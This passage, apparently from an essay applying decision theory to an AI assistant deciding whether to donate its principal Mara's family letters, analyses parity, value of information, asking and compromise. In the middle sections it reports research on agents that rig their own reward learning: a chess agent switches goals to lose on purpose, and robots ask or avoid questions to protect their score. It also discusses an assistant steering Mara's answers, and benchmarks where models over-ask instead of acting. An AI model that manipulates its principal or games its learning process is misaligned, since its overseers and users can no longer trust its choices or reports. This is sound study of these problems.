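If giving and keeping the letters are on a par, Chang would object even to Mara's picking arbitrarily, because she thinks a person can do better by committing to an option. In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argues that commitment can create reasons when the objective ones don't settle a choice. Someone who commits herself to becoming a philosopher thereby gains more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer. Someone who drifts into whichever career offers least resistance hasn't used this power. Chang holds that machines,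 however sophisticated, can't exercise it for us. If she is right, an assistant that donates the letters doesn't thereby give Mara a new reason for donating them.

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits in Artificial Intelligence* argues more broadly that machine learning needs a utility function and that utility functions can't capture choices between options on a par. It uses the case of fairness in machine learning to show that only human agency can resolve such choices in the design of AI systems. The argument about utility functions is weaker than it looks, because the assistant that Benavoli and colleagues designed has two utilities and can leave options unranked. The fairness case concerns the people who design a system, and extending it to an assistant that already has authority from its principal would take more argument.

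Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* also argues that some choices are unsuitable for delegation, depending on the structure of the choice and the values involved rather than on how much is at stake or whether the choice is personal. By that test, a person might reasonably delegate a momentous decision that has a correct answer but make a minor one themselves if the options are on a par.

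A defender of Caprice can answer Chang on her own terms, because Chang permits an arbitrary choice when the difficulty is indeterminacy. On the no-answer view, what Mara would have wanted is indeterminate, whether or not the options are on a par. This reply works if the assistant's only job is to follow Mara's wish. If the assistant must also weigh the merits of giving and keeping itself, it may still face parity.

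Williams goes further and denies that these are separate problems. He considers someone who can take a bag of goods to an arts charity, where it will do 20 units of good, or to a homeless charity, where it will do 25 units of a different kind. No fact settles exactly how to weigh the two kinds against each other, but the weight on the arts should be between 0.4 and 0.6.

At a weight of 0.4, the arts charity scores 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the homeless charity 0.6 × 25 = 15. At 0.6, the arts charity scores 12 and the homeless charity 10.

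Adding a point to the arts charity changes its scores to 9 and 13 and still doesn't settle the choice, as Chang expects of options on a par. She might reply that people facing hard choices have something to argue about, unlike people sorting borderline bald men. Williams attributes this difference to the stakes. When the answer decides whether Beta or Omega does forced labour, tossing a coin seems as callous as in any hard moral choice.

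Caprice doesn't recommend flipping a coin either, and in the letters case it forbids it. Williams, like Chang, wants people to take a side and let that constrain what they do later. The two accounts therefore give Mara similar practical advice, but they differ over her assistant. Williams's rules don't prevent a machine from taking a side, as long as it keeps to it. On Chang's account, Mara would still have the hard choice to make in the morning, and she could no longer make it if the assistant had donated the letters.

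## Asking the principal: when to ask and what the answer is

If the assistant can reach Mara before midnight, she can decide about the letters herself. Asking would interrupt her evening, a small loss, and Williams's rules give the assistant no reason to accept even a small loss to wait for her. Decision theory has a standard way to work out whether a reply is worth an interruption, but the method assumes that she already has a wish to report.

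### What a reply is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning a fact before choosing, compared with choosing now. Suppose Mara would report her wish without error. The assistant would then donate the letters if she wanted them given, which scores 10, and decline if she wanted them kept, which scores 6. At equal probabilities, asking first is worth:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

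Without asking, the assistant's best choice is the loan, at 4, so the value of information is 8 − 4 = 4.

After finding the scans that Mara sent to a historian, the assistant estimates a 0.8 probability that she would want the letters donated. Its best choice without asking is to donate them, which is worth 6. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, so the value of information is 9.2 − 6 = 3.2.

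| Probability that she would want the letters given | Best choice without asking | Worth without asking | Worth after asking | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Decline | 5.5 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | Lend | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.72 | Lend | 4.44 | 8.88 | 4.44 |
| 0.8 | Donate | 6 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | Donate | 9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |

If the interruption takes away one point, the assistant should ask whenever the probability that Mara would want the letters given is between about 0.07 and 0.94. Asking is worth most near 0.72, rather than at 0.5, where the two wishes are equally likely. The loan falls five points short of the best answer if she would want the letters given, but only three points short if she would want them kept. Asking therefore becomes more valuable as the probability rises, until donating becomes a better choice than the loan.

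The calculation also works if Mara might misreport her wish. Suppose her reply is right nine times in ten, whichever wish she has. A yes then raises the probability that she would want the letters given from 0.5 to 0.9, and donating is worth 8. A no lowers it to 0.1, and declining is worth 5. The average of these two values is 6.5, so the value of information falls from 4 to 2.5, which still justifies a one-point interruption.

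### A formula with a missing part

To reach 2.5, the assistant needed to know how likely Mara is to say yes if she would want the letters given, and how likely she is to say yes if she would want them kept. If she has no wish until she answers, neither chance is defined, because both depend on a wish that exists before the answer. The assistant may still be able to forecast her reply, but that forecast doesn't measure how accurately the reply reports a wish.

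The assistant could fill the gap by treating her reply as unrelated to either candidate wish. Then a yes is equally likely in both columns, the probability stays at 0.5 whatever she says, and the value of information is 4 − 4 = 0. The assistant would never interrupt her, because it would conclude that her making up her mind tells it nothing.

Or the assistant could count whatever she says as correct. If yes and no are equally likely, asking is then worth 8 again, and the formula gives 4 as before. This is better advice, but the 4 that the assistant subtracts for the loan is still an average over two columns, and neither column is correct if she hasn't decided. Counting every answer as correct also makes a yes that the assistant talked her into as good as any other.

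The no-answer view therefore needs another reason for asking, and Mara's settled wishes may provide one. She may have no view about the letters but still have a settled wish to be consulted before anyone gives away family papers, and another not to be asked which closing phrase to use in an email. An assistant can estimate these wishes as it would any others, because people often have firm views about which decisions they want to make themselves.

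### When one action suits every wish

An assistant sometimes doesn't need to ask its principal anything, even when it doesn't know what the principal wants. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this. It considers every complete set of preferences that fits what the agent knows and lists the acceptable actions for each. If an action is on every list, the agent should take it. If every list has at least one action but no action is on all of them, the agent should ask. If the request is impossible to satisfy, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to its terms.

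In one of their examples, four residents rank four apartments, with 1 as the best rank, and the agent has to pick the apartment whose worst rank from any resident is best. The table shows each apartment's worst rank under three versions of the first resident's preferences.

| First resident's ranking, best to worst | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
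| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If the agent doesn't know how this resident compares Apartments 1 and 3, either of the first two rows could be correct. Apartment 1 wins in both, so the agent should pick it without asking. If it doesn't know how the resident compares Apartments 1 and 2, either the first or the third row could be correct, and they have different winners, so it should ask. The missing comparison affects the choice only in the second case. If the residents want a rent of at most 7,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, no apartment qualifies. Learning more about their preferences won't help, but raising the rent limit to 10,000 would let them take Apartment 3.

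Li and colleagues built 4,320 prompts like these, covering apartments, meeting times, the allocation of objects and the matching of two groups. Half called for action, and the rest for a question or a change of terms. The prompts came in pairs that differed in whether the agent needed to intervene. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.57% of the prompts and got both members of a pair right 85.56% of the time. The second figure is lower mainly because a pair offers two chances to fail. If mistakes on the two members were unrelated, the expected figure would be about 85.28%.

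Both models made most of their errors on prompts where they should have acted. GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on these prompts, failing about 14% of them and fewer than 1% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on them. Both models were good at detecting missing information, but often failed to identify when it made no difference to what they should do.

Some of this was due to the instructions. On a subset of the prompts, Li and colleagues spelled out what each kind of response had to contain, and GPT-6 Astra's score on pairs rose from 85.74% to 89.17%. When they also required it to give evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, the score reached 95.19%. Working through the possible preferences one at a time seems to help a model recognize that the best action is the same under each.

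Both views of Mara's wish can accept the test. Suppose the museum offers to scan the letters at her home and leave the originals with her, and this scores +11 if she would want the letters given and +7 if she would want them kept. Scanning is now the best answer in both columns. On the estimation view, it is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 7 = 9 whether or not the assistant asks first, so the value of information is zero. On the no-answer view, it is determinately the best answer, and nothing about the choice remains unsettled. (Much depends on what counts as acceptable. If any score of at least 3 were good enough, the original loan would pass the test too, and the assistant would have no need to ask about that either.)

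The views differ when no action is best in both columns, as in the original table. Under the test, the assistant should ask, but the test doesn't account for the downside of interrupting Mara. An estimator does account for it. At a probability of 0.95, a reply is worth only 0.8 points, so an estimator wouldn't ask if the interruption takes away one point. On the no-answer view, the assistant still has a reason to ask even if it can accurately forecast Mara's reply, because she hasn't decided yet. She would probably find this pedantic for small matters, but it is much less pedantic when the assistant is about to give away her grandmother's letters for good.

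### A report or a decision

On the estimation view, Mara's reply is a report of her wish, and other evidence can outweigh it. If she wrote in her diary last year that no museum should ever have the letters, and tonight she gives a distracted yes, she may be mistaken about her own wish, and the assistant should check.

If Mara never had a wish, her reply is closer to a vote. Even if pollsters forecast an election perfectly, people would still have to vote, because a forecast can't put anyone in office. Similarly, the assistant may know what Mara is likely to say, but she hasn't chosen until she says it. The diary could still remind her of something she cares about, but it couldn't show that her decision was false.

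She can still decide badly, for example because she mistakenly thinks the letters will come back after a year. On either view, the assistant should correct this kind of factual mistake.

Someone who holds the estimation view can also care about Mara having her say. But they have to count it as a separate good, with its own points in the table, because an assistant with a good enough estimate could otherwise satisfy her wish without involving her. On the no-answer view, the main reason to ask is that the decision is hers.

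### Questions that steer the answer

An assistant that can influence Mara's decision may have a reason to push it in one direction. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. Such an agent has a set of possible reward functions, or rules for scoring outcomes, and a process for determining which one applies.

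Their main example is a child who can't choose between becoming a banker, which scores 10, and becoming a doctor, which scores 1. The child adopts whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. If it knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor, it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can shift the expected result in this way, and unriggable otherwise.

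Now suppose the parents always agree on a career, but the child doesn't know which one. Asking either parent reveals the answer. This process is uninfluenceable, meaning the result depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so the agent learns as any observer would.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play a game of chess, where a coin toss decides which side it plays and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can switch its goal to a win for the other side. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent switches because it can then meet its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

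They also trained simulated robots on a small grid, where a robot asked a parent by walking to that parent's square. When the mother was certain to say banker, the robot made a detour to ask her, although it could already predict her answer. It earned 9.5 points instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the robot avoided them and went for the money, because it could count banking as half right until it asked. It earned 4.9 points by its own accounting, but would have scored −0.1 under the answer it avoided. So an agent of this kind may ask pointless questions to get permission for what it was going to do anyway, and avoid useful ones because the answer could lower its score.

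In the letters case, suppose Mara will say yes if the assistant first asks about preserving history, and no if it first asks about her grandmother's privacy. Suppose the developers also score the assistant by how well it satisfies whatever wish she ends up with, giving 10 for a donation after a yes and 6 for a refusal after a no. The assistant gains four points by opening with history, and would still open that way if doing so took three points off its score. Armstrong and colleagues show the same thing with the child, who still asks its mother when asking her lowers the score for either career by one point.

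A careful estimator has no such motive. If it knew that opening with history always produced a yes, it would learn nothing from a yes and would look for a better question. The motive appears when the answer counts as the truth, the same assumption that made the value-of-information formula work. An assistant built on that assumption would ask Mara for her view and would benefit from steering her toward one view over the other.

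As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest tying the agent to an answer it can't affect. In their example, an agent told to follow the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now could write that goal itself. It could instead be told to follow the goal that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. Similarly, Mara's assistant could aim at what she would have said if the museum had telephoned her directly.

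This removes the incentive to steer, but on the no-answer view it does so by picking one set of circumstances out of many. She might have answered a letter differently from a telephone call. It also ties the assistant to the decision she would have made without its help, and she might have decided better after learning that visitors to the reading room can photograph whatever they like. The remedy is also hard to apply to a conversation. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and Mara modifies the assistant's goal every time she replies.

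### Wording, order and options

The assistant can't ask Mara anything without influencing her a little, but it can avoid steering her toward a particular answer. It should describe the museum's offer in plain terms, without calling a donation "preserving your grandmother's legacy" or a refusal "protecting her privacy". If it mentions legacy or privacy, it should mention both in the same message.

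The assistant should take particular care over the order in which it presents considerations, since the 1948 survey about foreign reporters showed how much order can matter when people have mixed feelings. It could use an order that its developers fixed before anyone knew which answer would score better. Alternatively, a random order would stop an assistant with many users from pushing them all toward the same answer, although Mara's answer might still depend on which consideration she read first.

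The options the assistant lists also affect Mara's answer. If it offers only a donation or a refusal, she may never think of a loan. It should include the loan and the possibility of asking the museum for more time. It should also let her say she hasn't decided, because survey respondents often produce opinions they don't have when nobody offers them "no opinion". Finally, it should tell her that the museum will take silence as a no, since she may otherwise think that ignoring the message keeps the matter open.

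Even a helpful draft can limit the changes a principal thinks to ask for. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at app screens that an AI system had generated, and came up with 332 changes when the researchers prompted them to consider some. But several said that a polished screen had discouraged them from thinking of any. One said that shadows and rounded corners looked like a finished product, and that plain boxes would have encouraged him to make changes. Another found that he could not think of anything better once he had seen the finished version.

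The study by Kim and colleagues is small and concerns screens rather than family papers, but it is a reason for caution about the approach in the off-switch game, where the assistant shows Mara a finished email donating the letters and waits for her to stop it. The draft lets her enforce a firm wish if she has one, but if she doesn't, she may accept the donation because it looks already decided. It would be better to first show her a short list of possible replies.

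On the estimation view, an assistant that breaks these rules gets poorer evidence, but it might be able to correct for the bias if it knows how strong the bias is. If it knows that its wording adds 20 percentage points to the yes answers, it can give each yes less weight. When the question helps to form the wish, there is no unbiased answer to recover, so the assistant has to ask Mara fairly in the first place.

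### Help with forming a preference

A rule against steering shouldn't stop the assistant from helping Mara think. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that AI agents rely too heavily on questions because they assume people can answer them. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not know that tread depth matters, so asking her how deep she wants it may not get a useful answer.

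Their model of such a person, CoPref, borrows three categories from economics. A person can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, when someone asks. She needs to see examples before she can state one about an "experience" feature, such as style, and she needs an explanation before she can state one about a "credence" feature, such as the choice between two technical fabrics. Mara may know at once whether she wants copies for the family. She may need to see how the museum displays other people's letters before she knows how she feels about that, and she may need someone to explain what a deed of gift is.

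Saracay and colleagues tested the model by asking 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

The researchers then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. An agent has up to five turns of conversation, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences the conversation has helped her form, and the pair succeeds if she picks the right item. With each of the five models tested, all older than GPT-6 Astra, the pair succeeded at most 56% of the time in any of the three areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but the pair succeeded only 27.6%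 of the time when she had to form them during the conversation.

Much of the difference came from how the agents talked with shoppers. No model helped shoppers form more than 54% of their preferences, and none volunteered explanations of technical features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm things shoppers had already said. When Saracay and colleagues replaced one model's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A good message from an assistant in Mara's position may therefore need more information and fewer questions.

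However, the benchmark simulates shoppers discovering a hidden wish rather than making up their minds, although Saracay and colleagues call the process construction. Each shopper has a target from the start, taken from a real customer's last purchase or last high rating, and her preference about every feature matches that target. The conversation determines how many of these preferences she becomes aware of, but it can't change any of them. If an agent helped her settle happily on a different sweater, the benchmark would count that as a failure. Because the target is fixed, an agent also can't gain by steering her towards an easier one.

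The sweater study involved real people and could in principle have captured new preferences. But the researchers counted a preference as formed if the participant wrote one down after seeing the examples, which doesn't show whether the examples created a taste or revealed an existing one.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) is a more demanding test of asking, again with settled answers. It adapts 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client without limit, and then builds the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, scoring 87.5% on those questions and delivering working software for 67 of the 100 jobs.

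Asking the client questions raised the share of jobs completed by GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, from 6% to 49%. The model completed 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start, so asking closed a little over 60% of the gap between having only the request and having all the requirements. It could have learned more by asking better questions, since the client had an answer to every one that mattered.

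Real clients may be less settled. In the original conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements clients added after their first request came in the first quarter of the exchange. Clients may have wanted the later additions all along and forgotten to mention them, or may have formed those wishes as the work progressed. *SWE-Clar* can't distinguish the two, because its simulated client answers from a fixed list of requirements.

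### Returning hard choices to people

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang attributes the hardest choices to parity. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes that AI be designed to recognize when options are on a par and involve a person at that point, instead of ranking them itself. The AI would treat the choice as unfinished until the person makes it.

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project to build such systems. In its hiring example, the software ranks candidates but flags a hard choice when two are on a par. The hiring committee then decides which values matter most for the job, and its decision changes how the software ranks later candidates. The team is also working on an app for personal decisions, which takes users through the values at stake, then invites them to commit to one option. The project is an early test of the idea, as it lasts one year and uses simplified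 models.

Chang thinks the system has to wait for a person because a machine can't make the commitment on that person's behalf. Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which covers a talk Chang gave in 2025, that Chang accepts a machine might predict a person's commitment. But she argues that if the person never made the commitment, a machine acting on the prediction would still be out of line with the person's values.

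This part of the proposal conflicts most directly with the estimation view. If the assistant were certain that Mara would commit to keeping the letters, the value of information would be zero, and an estimator would decline without asking her. For Chang, Mara would still have lost something, even though the letters stayed in the attic, because she would not have chosen to keep them.

One might object that a machine does hardly any harm by picking either of two options that are on a par. An interviewer for Cherwell put a similar objection to Chang, suggesting that AI would go wrong only in the hard cases. She compared the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice might be perfectly good, but the child would end up living the life the parents had in mind. Her reply is strong when a machine makes many of a person's choices over many years.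 It is weaker for one evening's correspondence, although an assistant that handles all of Mara's correspondence could eventually make that many choices for her.

A more practical problem is that hard choices are very common. Cheng reports that Chang's examples include whether to have children and whether to eat cereal or a doughnut. An assistant that asked about every one of them would be exhausting, and current models already tend to ask when they should act. So the proposal needs a way to decide which hard choices are worth a person's attention. Mara could provide part of the answer by committing in advance, for example by telling the assistant to settle anything about scheduling itself and to bring her anything about the family.

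The machine would also have to flag the right cases. A system that looks for parity between options might stop to ask about the letters even if Mara had committed herself to keeping them years ago. It might also fail to ask when one option seems clearly better but she has never thought about the choice. Even when a system flags a choice as difficult, it may still decide for her. *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, a press release from Harvard's Ash Center about a study in *AI and Ethics*, reports that leading models describe themselves as conflicted over hard ethical trade-offs and then choose decisively anyway.

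Letting Mara choose doesn't prevent the app from steering her either. An app that takes her through the values at stake has to put them in some order, and if her commitment then changes how the app ranks her later options, the app is learning its goal from answers it helped to produce. Chang's proposal needs the same safeguards on wording, order and options as any other way of asking, and may need stronger ones, because on Chang's account a commitment gives Mara new reasons that will affect her later choices.

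Mara may also decline to decide. Suppose she reads the message, thinks about it and replies, "Whatever you think is best." An assistant trying to estimate her wish has learned little, except perhaps that she doesn't feel strongly. On the no-answer view, she has decided only who should choose. The assistant now has clearer authority to answer the museum, but still has no wish of hers to follow in choosing the answer.

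## Hedging between candidate wishes

If Mara leaves the choice to her assistant, or it can't reach her before midnight, lending the letters looks like a sensible compromise. Lending scores +5 if she would want them given and +3 if she would want them kept, so it avoids the losses that donating or declining can bring. The assistant can work out when lending is best with simple arithmetic on the estimation view, but it is doubtful whether it may lend the letters at all on the no-answer view.

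### The range in which lending is best

Let p be the probability that Mara would want the letters given. The three answers then have these expected values:

Donating is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Declining is worth −4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 10p.

Lending is worth 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p.

Lending beats declining when 3 + 2p > 6 − 10p, which happens when p is above 0.25. It beats donating when 3 + 2p > 20p − 10, which happens when p is below 13/18, or about 0.72. An estimator therefore lends the letters when p is between 0.25 and about 0.72.

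Lending the letters instead of declining gains nine points if she would want them given and loses three if she would want them kept, so a one-in-four chance that she would want them given is enough to justify lending. Donating instead of lending gains five points in the first case and loses thirteen in the second, so the assistant has to be much surer that she would want them given.

The estimator lends even though it knows that some other answer would suit Mara better. If there is a 70% chance that she would want to donate, lending has no chance of matching her wish exactly, but it still has a higher expected value than donating. An assistant that only tried to match her wish as often as possible would donate.

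Not every compromise is worth making. Suppose the museum would borrow the letters for only ten years and keep them in its basement, so that lending scored +2 or −3. At a probability of about 0.53, donating and declining are each worth 0.67, while the loan is worth −0.33. The loan isn't the best option at any other probability either.

### Moderate readings of unclear laws

Courts face a similar choice when the usual methods of interpretation leave several readings of a statute open. Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, argues that judges should then act as honest agents of the political branches, rather than rely on their own judgment as legal scholars commonly assume they must. On this view, judges should minimize the expected dissatisfaction of "enactable" preferences, meaning those with enough political support to become law. This often favours a moderate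 reading, even when a more extreme one is more likely to match what legislators wanted.

For example, suppose a statute has a strict, a moderate and a lenient reading, each one step from the next, and legislators' dissatisfaction grows by one point for every step between the reading they wanted and the one they got.

| The court's reading | Chance that legislators wanted it | Expected dissatisfaction |
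|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 0.95 |
| Moderate | 25% | 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Lenient | 35% | 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05 |

The moderate reading is the best choice even though it is the least likely to match. With these distances, an extreme reading is better only if it has more than a 50% chance of matching. Garrett, reviewing Elhauge's later book on the subject in *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules*, describes his rule as applying when no reading has more than a 50% chance. She finds his proof persuasive but somewhat unreal, because it assumes courts judge likelihoods with some precision and because people disagree about what counts as moderate.

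Mara's assistant doesn't need a very precise estimate, since any value between 0.25 and 0.72 leads to the loan. The harder problem is deciding what counts as moderate. Someone who cares mainly about her grandmother's privacy might think a year of strangers reading the letters is nearly as bad as a donation, and dispute the +3.

Another of Garrett's objections comes close to the no-answer view. Elhauge wants courts to follow the current legislature's preferences when official action reveals them reliably. He argues that even the legislature that passed a law would favour this, because a legislature sitting in 2000 would gain influence over every older statute that courts interpret during its term and lose only some influence over how courts read its own statutes in 2100. Garrett replies that what a legislature would enact is indeterminate until it enacts something. The outcome depends on procedure,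 committees and which bill carries the measure, so judges could reach many different conclusions by imagining different scenarios. If she is right, there may be no fact about what the legislature would enact, and a court that puts a percentage on each reading may have nothing to estimate.

### A compromise that no sharpening favours

On the no-answer view, Caprice forbids the loan, because it isn't the best answer on either sharpening.

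Williams accepts this kind of result and illustrates it with a patient on the borderline between life and death. Doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. The excellent treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead, because the money could help others. If the doctors merely don't know whether the patient is alive, averaging can favour the mediocre treatment, because it might help and wastes little money. If there is no fact about whether the patient is alive, Williams's rules forbid the mediocre treatment, and the doctors have to choose arbitrarily between the excellent treatment and none.

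Other rules leave more room for compromise. Decision theorists devised several for people who have a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, shows with a numerical example that these rules can lead to different choices. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, three of the main rules reduce to ordinary expected value when the set contains only one probability. All three also reject any option when another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

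Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the set. Caprice applies the same test to the sharpenings alone, but Levi's set also includes their mixtures, so if it contains the probabilities 0 and 1, it contains everything in between. Lending is best from 0.25 to 0.72, so E-admissibility permits it alongside donating and declining. Levi's second step is to choose the permitted option with the best worst case, which here is the loan. Without mixtures, the same step led the assistant to decline.

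Maximality permits an option unless some other single option is better under every probability in the set. No answer in the letters table beats another in both columns, so all three are permissible, with or without mixtures. This test is so easy to pass that even the ten-year loan (+2 or −3) does, because it beats declining in the first column and donating in the second. E-admissibility rejects that loan because no probability makes it best.

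Maximin ranks options only by their worst scores. These are −10 for donating, −4 for declining and +3 for lending, so under maximin the assistant should lend. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call the rule absurdly extreme. It ranks an answer that scores 3.1 in both columns above one that scores 100 and 3. They add that in many real decisions every option has the same worst possible outcome, so the rule gives no guidance.

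Minimax regret compares each answer with the best one in the same column. The shortfall is the regret, and the rule picks the answer whose largest regret is smallest.

| The assistant's answer | Regret if she would want the letters given | Regret if she would want the letters kept | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Decline | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Lend for a year | 5 | 3 | 5 |

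The loan wins easily, but this result can depend on options that the assistant would never take. Suppose the assistant could also bind the family never to let the letters out of the house, which scores −20 in the first column and +18 in the second. Since 18 is now the best score in the second column, the largest regret for lending rises to 15, while the largest regret for declining stays at 14. The assistant should now decline, even though it rejects the new option.

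Minimax regret also assumes that a point is worth the same on both sharpenings. If points in the second column counted five times as much, the largest regrets in the original table would be 80, 14 and 15, and the rule would choose declining. On the no-answer view, it is hard to say what would determine the exchange rate. Maximality and E-admissibility over the full range of mixtures avoid this problem, because multiplying all the scores in one column by the same positive number doesn't change which answers they permit.

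If the one-year loan were unavailable, both maximin and minimax regret would also choose the ten-year loan over donating or declining. Yet a coin toss between donating and declining is worth 3 or −2, one point more than the ten-year loan in each column. Of these rules, E-admissibility with mixtures best separates good compromises from bad ones.

### Mixtures and a wish for a loan

Williams refuses to add mixtures to his set and says that insisting on them would be "utterly ad hoc" when the uncertainty comes from indeterminacy. Mixtures are natural for ordinary uncertainty, where someone who takes seriously both a 20% and a 60% chance of a recession has little reason to rule out 40%. But each member of Williams's set comes from a sharpening, and if the assistant knows everything about Mara, neither sharpening gives a probability of 0.5. A probability of 0.5 would mean that the assistant was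 unsure about a fact, and on this view it already knows all the relevant facts.

He concedes that leaving out mixtures contributes to Elga's puzzle, in which Caprice seems to forbid Alpha from making a worthwhile delay. If the set included every mixture, delaying would have the highest expected value for survival probabilities between 0.08 and 0.12, so Levi's test would permit it.

The prohibition on lending disappears if any candidate wish ranks the loan first. Mara might happily let a museum borrow family papers but want them back. If that is one admissible way of completing her values, the loan is best on one sharpening and Caprice permits it. An assistant that listed only "give" and "keep" as candidates could rule out the loan just because its list was too short.

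The same thing happens if the columns represent two of Mara's values instead of two complete wishes. Suppose the first column scores each answer for history and the second for her grandmother's privacy, and it is unsettled how much weight history should get. Each admissible weight is then a sharpening. The formulas for expected value still apply, with p as the weight on history, so lending is best at every weight between 0.25 and 0.72. If all weights from 0 to 1 are admissible and evenly spread, Randomize lends the letters with a probability of about 0.47. If only weights between 0.4 and 0.6 are admissible, lending is always worth at least 3.8 and the alternatives at most 2. Lending is then best on every sharpening, so it is determinately the right answer.

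Someone who has never weighed history against privacy seems better described this way than by two complete and opposite wishes. Caprice would therefore forbid compromise less often in practice than the original letters case suggests, though it would still forbid it when every admissible wish favoured one extreme or the other.

### Compromising on someone else's behalf

Suppose, then, that the original two columns are the only candidates. One can defend the ban on lending by pointing out that lending is not the best option on either sharpening, whereas donating the letters is right on one of them.

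But an estimator that lends also knows that another answer would be better, and nobody thinks it irrational for that reason. The estimator can justify its choice by the probabilities, which isn't possible here. Still, the ban seems too strict when the compromise is very good. Suppose the loan scored 9.9 in one column and 5.9 in the other, 0.1 below the best answer in each. Caprice would still forbid it and leave a choice between donating, which might score −10, and declining, which might score −4. If the loan scored 10.1 and 6.1 instead, Caprice would require it.

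Taking a side may have some value for a person making her own decision. Williams notices that his model has "a kind of bias to authentic, first-person decision-making". On this model, an arbitrary choice that the person makes herself is better than a coin toss with the same chances, because the toss is an attempt to stay neutral. For Mara's assistant, neutrality between her possible wishes is much easier to defend, because the assistant has no stake of its own in whether she turns out to be generous or private.

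A job example in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) strengthens the case for the loan. Suppose you can take a salary of $160,000 with 35 days' vacation, or a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, less of both than the fixed package, so you would presumably prefer the fixed package if you value money and vacation in proportion to their amounts. You can prefer it to the gamble even if you don't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

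Mara is in a similar position if her assistant follows Randomize. Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing a lottery, but Mara isn't the one choosing. She faces an even chance of a donation or a refusal, and that gamble is worse for her than the loan in both columns. She could sensibly tell her assistant to prefer a good compromise to an arbitrary pick, even if she had no idea what she wanted done with the letters.

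The assistant can also hedge against a decision that Mara has yet to make. If she is equally likely to say yes or no when she reads the museum's message at breakfast, 0.5 is the probability of a real event, and the loan's expected value is again 4, measured by the wish she will have in the morning. Alpha can't use this defence, because nothing that happens later will settle whether he is Omega. For Mara, the defence works only if she does decide and the assistant's choice doesn't sway her decision. It also judges the assistant's action at midnight by what she will want afterwards instead of what she would have wanted, which seems reasonable here because she will live with the result.

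Banning compromise seems to be a flaw in a rule for assistants, at least when the compromise is good under every candidate wish and the principal may settle the matter later. Caprice gives the right result in the ten-year loan case.

### Hare's puzzle about a small bonus

In *Take the sugar*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) describes a case in which a small bonus seems to settle a choice between options that a person can't rank. The person has no preference between two items, A and B, and still has none if either becomes slightly better. In the version that Bales and colleagues discuss, a coin toss puts A in one of two opaque boxes and B in the other. A second toss determines which box also gets a dollar, and the person sees the dollar go into the right-hand box.

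| Your choice | If A is in the right-hand box | If B is in the right-hand box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right-hand box | A and a dollar | B and a dollar |
| Take the left-hand box | B | A |

The argument for taking the dollar is that either box gives you an even chance of A or B, and the right-hand box adds a dollar. If there were only one box, containing A or B, and you could take it with or without a dollar, you would obviously take the dollar. Hare leans towards prospectism, the theory that an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on some coherent way of completing your preferences. However you complete them, the dollar gives the right-hand box a higher expected value.

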